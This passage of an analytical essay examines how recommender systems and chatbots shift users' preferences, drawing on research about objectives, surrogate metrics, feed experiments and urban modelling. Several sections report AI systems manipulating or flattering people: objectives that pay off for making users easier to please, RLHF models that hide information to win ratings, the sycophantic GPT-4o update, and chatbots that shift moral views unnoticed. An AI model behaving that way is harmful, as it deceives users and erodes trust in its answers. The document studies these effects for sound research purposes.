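| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
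|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps on, the objective recommends turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By his original standards, ten steps of exposure would score −1,000.

Adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to the defense that, if the numbers are right, Bob really does get more of what he values. Comparing the two versions' scores poses the same problem as comparing the fishery's benefits with the farmers' in the valley, but within one person. Adding scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Over ten steps, the original Bob could prevent the exposure by reporting a first cost of more than 800 instead of 100. The conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores.

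### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose scores count and test them on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Recommendation for Bob | Recommendation for Derek |
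|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Show | Leave alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Show | Push, except at the last step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Don't show | Push |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Don't show | Push |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Don't show | Leave alone |
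| Myopic | The person's at that moment, with no weight on later steps | Don't show | Push |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could reach | Don't show | Leave alone |

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time use something close to this objective. As Bob's case shows, they can score higher by making users easier to please.

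Judging by final preferences takes hindsight into account, but it permits anything the person will eventually approve of. In Bob's case, one step is enough, because the exposure itself leads him to score it at 100. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

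An objective based on people's initial preferences can lock people into them, even though it looks safer because the system seems to have no reason to change preferences that will never affect its score. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when developers measure his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to change his mind. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a client's unhealthy thinking because he endorsed it at the start. The objective can also change preferences as a side effect. It pushes Derek to become a poet and keeps him one, because his later unhappiness doesn't count.

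The natural-shifts objective avoids some of this lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. But it still leads the system to influence Derek's preferences, and using it means giving up on helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Adding a strict ban on altering preferences protects Derek but leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the examples.

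A privileged objective works if somebody picks the right preferences. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put people in that condition and ask them what they want, so someone has to use moral judgement to choose the preferences. Even well-chosen preferences can undermine themselves, as Derek's ambition does.

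The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and the system then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that pass. The original Bob scores each exposure 110 points lower than doing nothing, so no policy that includes one can pass. The drawback is excessive caution, because the more a person's possible selves disagree, the more likely it is that only inaction will pass.

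### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

A program that plans only two steps ahead under the real-time objective does not influence Bob. Shorter horizons rule out influence that takes many steps and leave less time to make up for the score lost at the start. Conversely, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon can make influence the best policy. Their proof covers a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and predictable, irreversible changes, and it requires that the average score per step can be higher after the influence than it could ever be without it.

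But a short horizon also hides delayed harm. Clickbait attracts readers at first but makes them distrust the site later. A program that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the valley, a program that planned one year at a time couldn't plan to wean the crews off fishing, but it would also miss the loss of fish four years later.

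Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Better measurement wouldn't solve this, because their analysis already assumes full knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

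### Which influence is legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues have a stronger argument than the flaws in eight objectives, since a ninth might still work. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised, she is glad she was nudged and wants the trainer to do it whenever she is tired.

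Diana and Bob have identical scores, and each action has the same effects in both cases. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores and the effects can recommend both.

This doesn't rule out a formula that uses more information, such as how the person came to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. They doubt that designers could model everything relevant to a system as broad as a social network, which may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

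*Second-order preferences*, which are preferences about what to want, are an obvious addition. Alice had one when she asked the assistant to ignore her future cravings. They help when they stay the same while other preferences change. If Diana wants to be an active person even when she is too tired to move, the trainer has some reason to nudge her. Bob's second-order preferences might change along with his other preferences, in which case they would provide no independent basis for judging the change.

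Consent in advance settles many ordinary cases, including most teaching and therapy, but people may not know what they are agreeing to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they can't assess beforehand. They also cite Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. If the present self sets the weights, the result could be first-period dictatorship within a single life.

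Someone has to define what counts as doing nothing, even if a do-nothing baseline seems more neutral. A news feed must show something, and a dam that keeps its gates shut still affects everyone downstream. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Doing nothing can also be bad for people, as when a student never meets a teacher and keeps the interests they already had.

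Another test is how the change happened. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* distinguishes revising a view for reasons, such as new evidence or an overlooked value, from giving in to insistence or displeasure. The paper applies this distinction to AI assistants, but it could also apply to their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short AI dialogues weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If the dialogues worked by giving people good evidence, the change passes this test, even though an objective based on people's initial preferences could count it as a loss.

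The test is probably the best of these for Bob. It is less useful for Diana, whose mood changes because she exercises, not because someone gave her an argument. People also disagree about what counts as a good reason, and a committed conspiracy theorist will think he has many good reasons for his beliefs.

### A jury that keeps up with changing values

People's values also change without AI. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes a scenario in which researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, an early meeting on AI, had built a working system and aligned it with their own values. If people had used that system as widely as they use language models today, it would still be holding society to the moral views of the 1950s. The proposal's jury of reward models, which votes on the AI's draft answers, is meant to prevent this *value lock-in* by changing as new participants join.

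Updating the jury takes little work because a few numbers describe each person. Developers first collect comparisons from many people and fit a small set of shared reward functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$. Person $n$'s reward function is a weighted mix of them, $R_n = \sum_k w_{nk}V_k$, so adding a juror only requires fitting $K$ weights. The main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Adding near-copies of an answer can change the result of a Borda count but not of instant-runoff voting.

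Nobody can survey future people, so the proposal's experiment simulated past ones. It used six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Most of the simulated 16th-century jurors valued authority and purity highly and put a negative weight on equality, while most of the 21st-century jurors did the reverse. In 86% to 91% of cases, the fitted models ordered a pair of answers as the simulated jurors would have.

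Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. In seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually produced the same winner. When the jury mixed three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and a simple count of first-choice votes usually selected the 16th-century jury's answer. The Borda count and the Copeland rule usually selected the 20th-century jury's answer.

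The experiment shows that the method can recover differences between groups if those differences fit its six concerns. It can't show how real values change, because the researcher set the typical weights for each century by hand. The shared reward functions also stay fixed, so if people start to care about something those functions don't capture, no choice of weights can represent it.

The proposal also limits how far the jury can fall behind. Suppose the jury includes people recruited in the last $\omega$ periods, and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per period. The distance between the jury's values and the population's is then at most

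$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The first term comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, the second from having a limited number of jurors, and the third from keeping jurors recruited in earlier years. With yearly recruitment, a five-year jury could be out of date by up to $2\delta$, and an eleven-year jury by up to $5\delta$. The eleven-year jury has more jurors, so its sampling error tends to be smaller.

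This guarantee applies whatever causes the values to change. If the AI system itself has changed what people want, the jury will reflect that change just as accurately, and so will the system's next decisions. This can create a self-reinforcing loop.

### When the assistant pulls people back

An assistant that tracks someone's values can also slow their development. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a person whose circumstances gradually change, along with the values that would suit them best. The person adapts to the new circumstances, while the assistant learns the person's values from past behaviour and pulls the person towards that picture. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, the person's values end up behind their circumstances by

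$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which circumstances change, $w$ is how quickly the person adapts without help, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person. That picture trails the person by $v/\lambda$, so the assistant always pulls the person backwards.

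With the default settings in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations ($w = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $v = 0.002$), the lag is 0.04 without an assistant. It rises to 0.08 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and to 0.24 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The gap between the person and the assistant's picture of them stays at 0.02 throughout, so the person gets no warning that the lag is growing. They call this a *trust trap*, in which the assistant seems to understand its user perfectly while both fall behind.

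Faster updating reduces the lag, which falls back to 0.08 under the strongest pull if $\lambda$ rises to 0.5. This supports replacing jurors often, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats some values as best suited to the circumstances, so falling behind is harmful by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be right. The model also assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, whereas the system in Bob's example pushes him towards something new.

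### How much AI systems shift preferences

Recent experiments have measured this influence directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to support people's thinking without recommending a decision, and the instructions named no values.

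Everyone then completed a questionnaire about their values. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests and less to their relations with others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their answers shifted, so asking users whether they trust an assistant may not reveal its influence.

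The effects of deliberate persuasion lasted longer in a smaller study. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with another that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. The table gives average ratings for people who returned after two weeks.

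| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The immediate shifts were large, at about 0.8 standard deviations towards leniency and 1.6 towards strictness. Ratings for the acts in the neutral conversations didn't change significantly. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, some of the shift could have been extreme ratings moving back towards it by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out, but the sample was small.

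AI can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both in people who had first wanted an AI and in those who had first wanted a human.

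About two-thirds of the participants had preferred an AI from the start, so most of this gap comes from people who warmed to humans after talking to one. Some of the change also looks like learning, because people who had wanted a human rated the AI as more supportive after talking to it than they had expected. Carroll and colleagues think a change in beliefs about the world should generally not count as a change in preferences, though they admit the two are hard to separate.

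Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This would count as success under an objective based on real-time satisfaction, even if some participants had begun the month hoping to rely more on their friends.

Random assignment let these researchers separate AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The developers of an adaptive jury could do the same by asking a random group of people to go without the system for a while, then comparing their weights with those of regular users. A difference would show that the jury was partly tracking the system's own influence. This would be practical for a chatbot but not for the valley, where everyone depends on the same dam.

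## Judging delayed outcomes by early measurements

Comparing people who use a system with people who don't can take years to show a difference, and developers rarely wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Yet the companies want to know about outcomes such as how many people will still be using the site in six months.

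Training requires measurements even sooner. A news feed has to select the next post now, and *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a broad goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help it decide which post to show to whom. A click arrives within seconds and can be traced to one post, but if someone closes their account in March, nobody can tell which of the thousands of posts since October drove them away. Developers therefore train on a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure now and use in place of an outcome they can't. In the valley, a count of young fish each autumn could be a proxy for the catch four years later.

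### When an early measure is enough

An early measure can replace a late outcome if it carries the whole effect of the decision on that outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this *surrogate condition* in 1989. In symbols:

$$P(Y \mid S, X, A) = P(Y \mid S, X)$$

Here $A$ is the decision, $S$ is the early measure, $Y$ is the late outcome, and $X$ is what we knew about the person beforehand. The condition is that once we know $S$ and $X$, also knowing $A$ doesn't help us predict $Y$. The autumn fish count meets this condition if low flow reduces the catch only by killing young fish. If low flow also stunts the survivors, the count will make the policy look better than it is.

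Suppose a news feed has 100 users. In past records, 80% of the people who clicked a lot in their first week were still using the feed a year later, compared with 40% of those who clicked little. Under the old ranking, 50 people click a lot, so 60 of the 100 stay. A new ranking full of clickbait gets 70 people to click a lot. Based on the past records, we would expect 0.8 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 68 to stay. But readers feel cheated, the retention rates drop to 60% and 30%, and only 51 stay. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*, in which a decision improves the early measure but worsens the outcome.

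A proxy can also mislead when the decision does no harm. Perhaps people with more free time both click more and stay longer. Getting 20 busy people to click more doesn't give them any free time, so 60 people still stay and the predicted gain of eight does not occur. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes this problem, where a hidden cause affects both the early measure and the late outcome, from the clickbait problem, where part of the effect bypasses the early measure.

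Using several early measures can help with the first problem. A *surrogate index* predicts the late outcome from all of them:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s, X = x\,]$$

Analysts fit this prediction to records of people whose late outcomes they already know. They then apply it to everyone in a new experiment and compare the two groups' average predictions. Suppose the news feed's operator also asks users after a week whether they are satisfied.

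| First week | Share who stay a year | Users under old ranking | Users under new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a lot, satisfied | 90% | 40 | 28 |
| Clicks a lot, not satisfied | 40% | 10 | 42 |
| Clicks little, satisfied | 50% | 30 | 6 |
| Clicks little, not satisfied | 25% | 20 | 24 |
| **Expected to stay** | | **60** | **51** |

With one more survey question, the index gives the right answer after a week. This works here because the clickbait drives people away only by making them dissatisfied, which the survey measures.

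*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The experiment must assign people to the two groups without bias, given what is known about them, and the link between early and late measures must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Developers can break that link by optimizing for the early measure. In an example from the workshop, a team finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

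### How often early results mislead

For companies' own goals, early results are usually a decent guide. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that 14 days of data at Netflix led to the same conclusions as 63 days about 95% of the time. However, the early index caught only 65% to 79% of the changes that proved clearly beneficial at 63 days. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, while policies that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

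Most of the workshop's experts thought effects rarely change direction over time. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the same outcome. But they named some exceptions, including content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
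| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher than in a comparison group after a year |

The claim that reversals are rare also rests on a selective record. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually end an experiment early if its first results are very good or very bad, and reserve long experiments for their most important changes. A more basic problem is that the late outcomes in these studies are mostly use and revenue. A proxy could predict both perfectly and still not show how a feed affects its users' friendships or their country's politics.

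### Facebook's new objective

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that interaction was better for well-being than passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. It also reports another motive for the change, a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

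"Meaningful social interactions" became the early measure of well-being, the delayed outcome. A like scored 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Before the multipliers were applied, a quarrel with 20 long comments scored as much as 600 likes.

The change affected four groups differently:

- **Users** found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.
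- **Publishers** lost readers, as Facebook's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) had warned they might. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart, though these totals include whatever else changed in those months.
- **Advertisers** pay for attention. Time on the site fell, which left less room for adverts, but the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August.
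- **The public** got angrier politics, according to Facebook's researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

The Polish example shows why an ordinary experiment could miss the harm. If Facebook ranks posts differently for two groups of users, both groups' feeds still draw on the same posts. Political parties write for the whole platform, so their shift towards attacks reaches both groups, and comparing the groups doesn't reveal it.

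Staff proposed fixes, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost for civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare down long chains. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other posts if it would substantially lower the measure of meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure as a sign of well-being, but was now protecting it from attempts to improve the feed.

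The evidence is mostly memos and what parties and publishers told Facebook, so it can't show how much of the anger the ranking caused. Facebook's spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The user surveys are harder to dismiss because they measured something closer to the stated goal and many answers were unfavorable.

### What people click on and what they say they want

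Asking users directly seems an obvious improvement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets without seeing which list each came from.

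Tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Participants wanted them only slightly more (0.06), and they wanted the political ones less (−0.18). A platform that measured only engagement would have judged the ranking a success, since Twitter's own experiments had shown that it increased time on the site.

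Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore serve users better than ranking by clicks, without doing much for a public that includes both sides. The list drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

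Some kinds of engagement are better proxies than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with users' values (−0.15).

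Replies could explain the gap. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who keeps arguing with posts they dislike may get more of them. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

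### Longer experiments with different feeds

The studies by Milli and Epstein and their co-authors describe feeds at one moment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one and followed them for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

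Switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the change in opinions. People had begun following accounts that the algorithmic feed showed them, and they kept following those accounts afterwards. Testing a system by removing it can therefore miss its lasting effects. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but that result can't rule out effects from when people first started using the algorithm. X's algorithm also demoted posts from traditional media, so it affected publishers too.

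In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of alternatives. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the normal feeds. Everyone else got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted constructive posts or one that added news from a range of reliable sources.

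| Outcome, averaged over the five alternatives | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' reported experience | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Daily time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Daily time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| Daily time on X | +0.32 minutes |

The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with how much the gap usually grows in two and a half years in the United States. The effect is small, and they found none on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the extension didn't work on phones and gave politicians and publishers no reason to write differently.

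Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations and gave news publishers more space, but it worsened users' reported experience by 0.068 standard deviations. A platform that trained on users' satisfaction would have dropped the added news. On X, by contrast, the alternatives on average reduced hostility and increased the time available for adverts, so the interests of advertisers and the public didn't have to conflict there.

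### A chatbot that flattered its users

User ratings can be a poor proxy for a chat assistant's usefulness, because a pleasing answer and a useful one can look the same when the user rates them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

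OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

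Standard test results had looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. As in the clickbait example, adding more early measures helps only if one of them detects the harm.

Another approach is to delay the rating. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues asked for feedback after showing the rater a simulated consequence of the assistant's advice. Suppose a shopper needs a television with a particular feature, and the assistant wrongly implies that a model has it. The shopper may rate the assistant highly straight after the conversation, but will give a lower rating after a simulated purchase shows that the feature is missing. Training on immediate ratings made simulated shoppers more satisfied but served them worse.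 They were better served when the assistant was trained on ratings given in hindsight, and this advantage held in a study with real people.

Rating a response after simulating its consequences works well when they are easy to simulate, as with a missing feature. Simulating what two years of advice will do to a marriage is much harder, and the rater won't see any harm the simulator leaves out. Hindsight also doesn't determine whose judgement should count if the assistant has changed what the person wants.

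### Steering a feed towards a long-run target

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, propose treating a feed like a heating system, which repeatedly measures the gap between the present state and a target and corrects it. The fast part of their scheme ranks posts every few seconds, and the slow part sets targets for weeks or months ahead.

The fast part adds a bonus to items from any group that is behind schedule:

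$$\tilde{r} = r + k\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{t-1}{T}\,\varepsilon - s_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $r$ is how relevant the item is to the user, $\varepsilon$ is the number of views its group should get by step $T$, $s_{t-1}$ is the number it has had so far, and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose local news should get 700 views in a week. By the start of day 4 it should have had 300, so if it has had only 200, each local story gets a bonus of $100k$. The feed can catch up on days when more people want local news, which sacrifices less relevance than meeting a quota every hour.

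The slow part chooses $\varepsilon$ by predicting how users and creators will respond over time. In one example, 200 people in two large groups get a value of 0.9 from a popular creator, and ten people get 0.9 from a niche one. A feed that gives everyone their favourite shows the niche creator to under 5% of users. Creators tend to leave if their share of users falls below about 10%, and after the niche creator leaves, the ten fans get 0.2 from the popular one.

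To keep the niche creator, the feed could also show the creator's work to 22 people in the large group that likes it somewhat, at 0.4 each. This would raise the creator's share to about 15%.

| Policy | Value per person, larger groups | Value per person, niche fans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche creator leaves | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.20 | 182 |
| Feed protects niche creator | 0.90 and 0.79 | 0.90 | 178 |

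Protecting the creator lowers the total value but raises the value to the worst-off group from 0.20 to 0.79. Maximising the total therefore means letting the creator go, while maximin means protecting them. A control system can reach a long-run target efficiently, but someone has to choose the aggregation rule that determines which target is best.

It also needs a correct model of how people respond. If the niche creator would leave at anything below 20%, protection at a lower level still has its drawbacks, and the creator leaves anyway. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that validated models of how people respond are scarce and that their own simulations are deliberately simple. One simulation assumes that people engage most with content they agree with, although they note that people also engage with what enrages them, as the replies on X suggest. Long delays add another risk, because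 a controller that corrects too strongly before its earlier corrections have taken effect can produce the same endless cycle as the operator of the storage pond.

### The cost of waiting

Sigerson and colleagues say that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but waiting for the real outcome can harm people too. Facebook left a random group of users unprotected from clickbait for two years, and so learned that clickbait eventually reduces activity. If a change is good, waiting denies it to everyone outside the experiment. Waiting longer also reduces the reliance on proxies without ending it, because any experiment has to stop at some point, as does the five-year horizon in liver allocation.

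Early measures are most valuable for stopping harm. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because of how the model was behaving, before learning whose decisions it had damaged. A false alarm causes a delay, but a missed problem can expose millions of people to harm for years. It therefore makes sense to act more readily on a bad early sign than on a good one, and to keep a few long experiments running to check whether the early measures still predict later outcomes.

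The water authority has even more reason not to wait. Suppose a new release policy kills most of the young fish each spring. If the authority watches only the catch, it will see nothing wrong until year 4, after losing most of four generations of fish. The catch will then stay poor through year 7 even if the authority restores the flow at once. If it counted young fish each autumn, it could change the policy after losing only one generation. It would still need to record the catch four years later, in case the fish that survive to autumn now die before they can be caught.

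## How a model can hide the values in its objective

Suppose the water authority publishes its whole model, with every equation and every autumn fish count. A fisher who can program could run it and get the same release schedule, but she might still not learn why the schedule suits the farmers so well. The reason could be something the authority left out, or a number whose effect nobody has explained. A model is *opaque* in this sense when the people it affects cannot find out which interests its objective favours. Keeping the code secret makes a model opaque, but a model can also be opaque when its code is public.

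Each choice in the table looks technical, and each one favours somebody.

| Where the value sits | A choice for the valley | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Model boundary | Leave the fish out | Farmers |
| Categories | Keep one figure for all farmers | Large farms, whose gains can mask small farms' losses |
| Time horizon | Stop after four years | Farmers, because the catch hasn't fallen yet |
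| Discount factor | Use 0.9 instead of 0.95 | Farmers, if the fishery's gain takes years to arrive |
| Weights | Count every unit of money equally | Whoever earns most from a unit of water |
| What counts as improvement | Raise residents' average income | Those who stay, since the average can rise when poor crews leave |

Modellers can hide values in an objective without acting in bad faith. Meadows and Robinson (1981), in *Insuring the Usefulness of Models in Forecasting Human Needs*, wrote that nobody can start a modelling study without a bias, and that the trouble comes from hiding it. They told modellers and clients to state their biases and look for evidence against them, which works only for biases people know they have.

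### The city in *Urban Dynamics*

Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, published the equations of his city model in *Urban Dynamics* (1969). He began the work in 1968, after John Collins, who had just stepped down as mayor of Boston, moved into the office next to his at MIT. Forrester used no empirical data. According to *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974* (Wood, 2012), he drew on Collins and on a committee of developers and businessmen who had helped Collins rebuild Boston.

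The model has nine stocks: new, mature and declining businesses; premium, worker and "underemployed" housing; and managers, workers and the underemployed. Twenty-two flows fill and drain them. The simulation starts with mostly empty land and runs for 250 years. For about a century the city grows by building on new land. When the land runs out, the buildings age. Old business premises provide fewer jobs, while old houses hold more people, who are also poorer.

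*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes a social trap in which cheap housing attracts poor people until they far outnumber the jobs, and the inflow stops only when living standards have fallen far enough to deter newcomers. Forrester tested four popular remedies on a simulated stagnant city: job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing. Their results ranged from neutral to highly detrimental. Demolishing 5% of the worst housing each year and making it easier to build new businesses worked in the simulation. Over the next fifty years, business and skilled employment grew and the number of underemployed people fell.

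### An outside world that absorbs whoever leaves

Forrester placed the city in a "limitless environment". People move in when the city is more attractive than its surroundings and leave when it is less so. The surroundings never fill up or get worse, and the model doesn't track people after they leave.

This affects what counts as success. A hypothetical city has 100 adults, 40 of them unemployed. Demolition removes the homes of 20 unemployed people, and they leave the city. The unemployment rate falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has found a job.

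In Forrester's simulation, some underemployed people left the city and others moved into skilled work. He maintained that a city could revive without driving out its poor residents. But a mayor who sees only the falling number of underemployed people can't tell how many found better work, how many left, and how many never came.

Forrester wrote that the four remedies failed "regardless of the criteria used for judgment", whether the criterion was the city's economic health or the long-run effect on its low-income population. Both criteria cover only effects inside the city. He also wrote that urban programmes succeed only if they eventually raise the average quality of life in the whole country. He could not use his model to apply that test to demolition, because the model left out the rest of the country.

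Later modellers moved the boundary. Clancy and Zaini (2024), in *Questioning Forrester's Ethics*, describe an early extension that added suburbs, whose commuters took city jobs and whose residents drained city resources. Other versions divided the city into as many as 16 zones. Forrester's general theory of ageing and decline survived these changes, but a plan confined to one area could now look successful there while making other areas worse, an effect the original boundary had hidden. *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* (2020), a critique from within system dynamics, compared *Urban Dynamics* with cities in the United States and the developing world, and its results challenge Forrester's choice of boundary.

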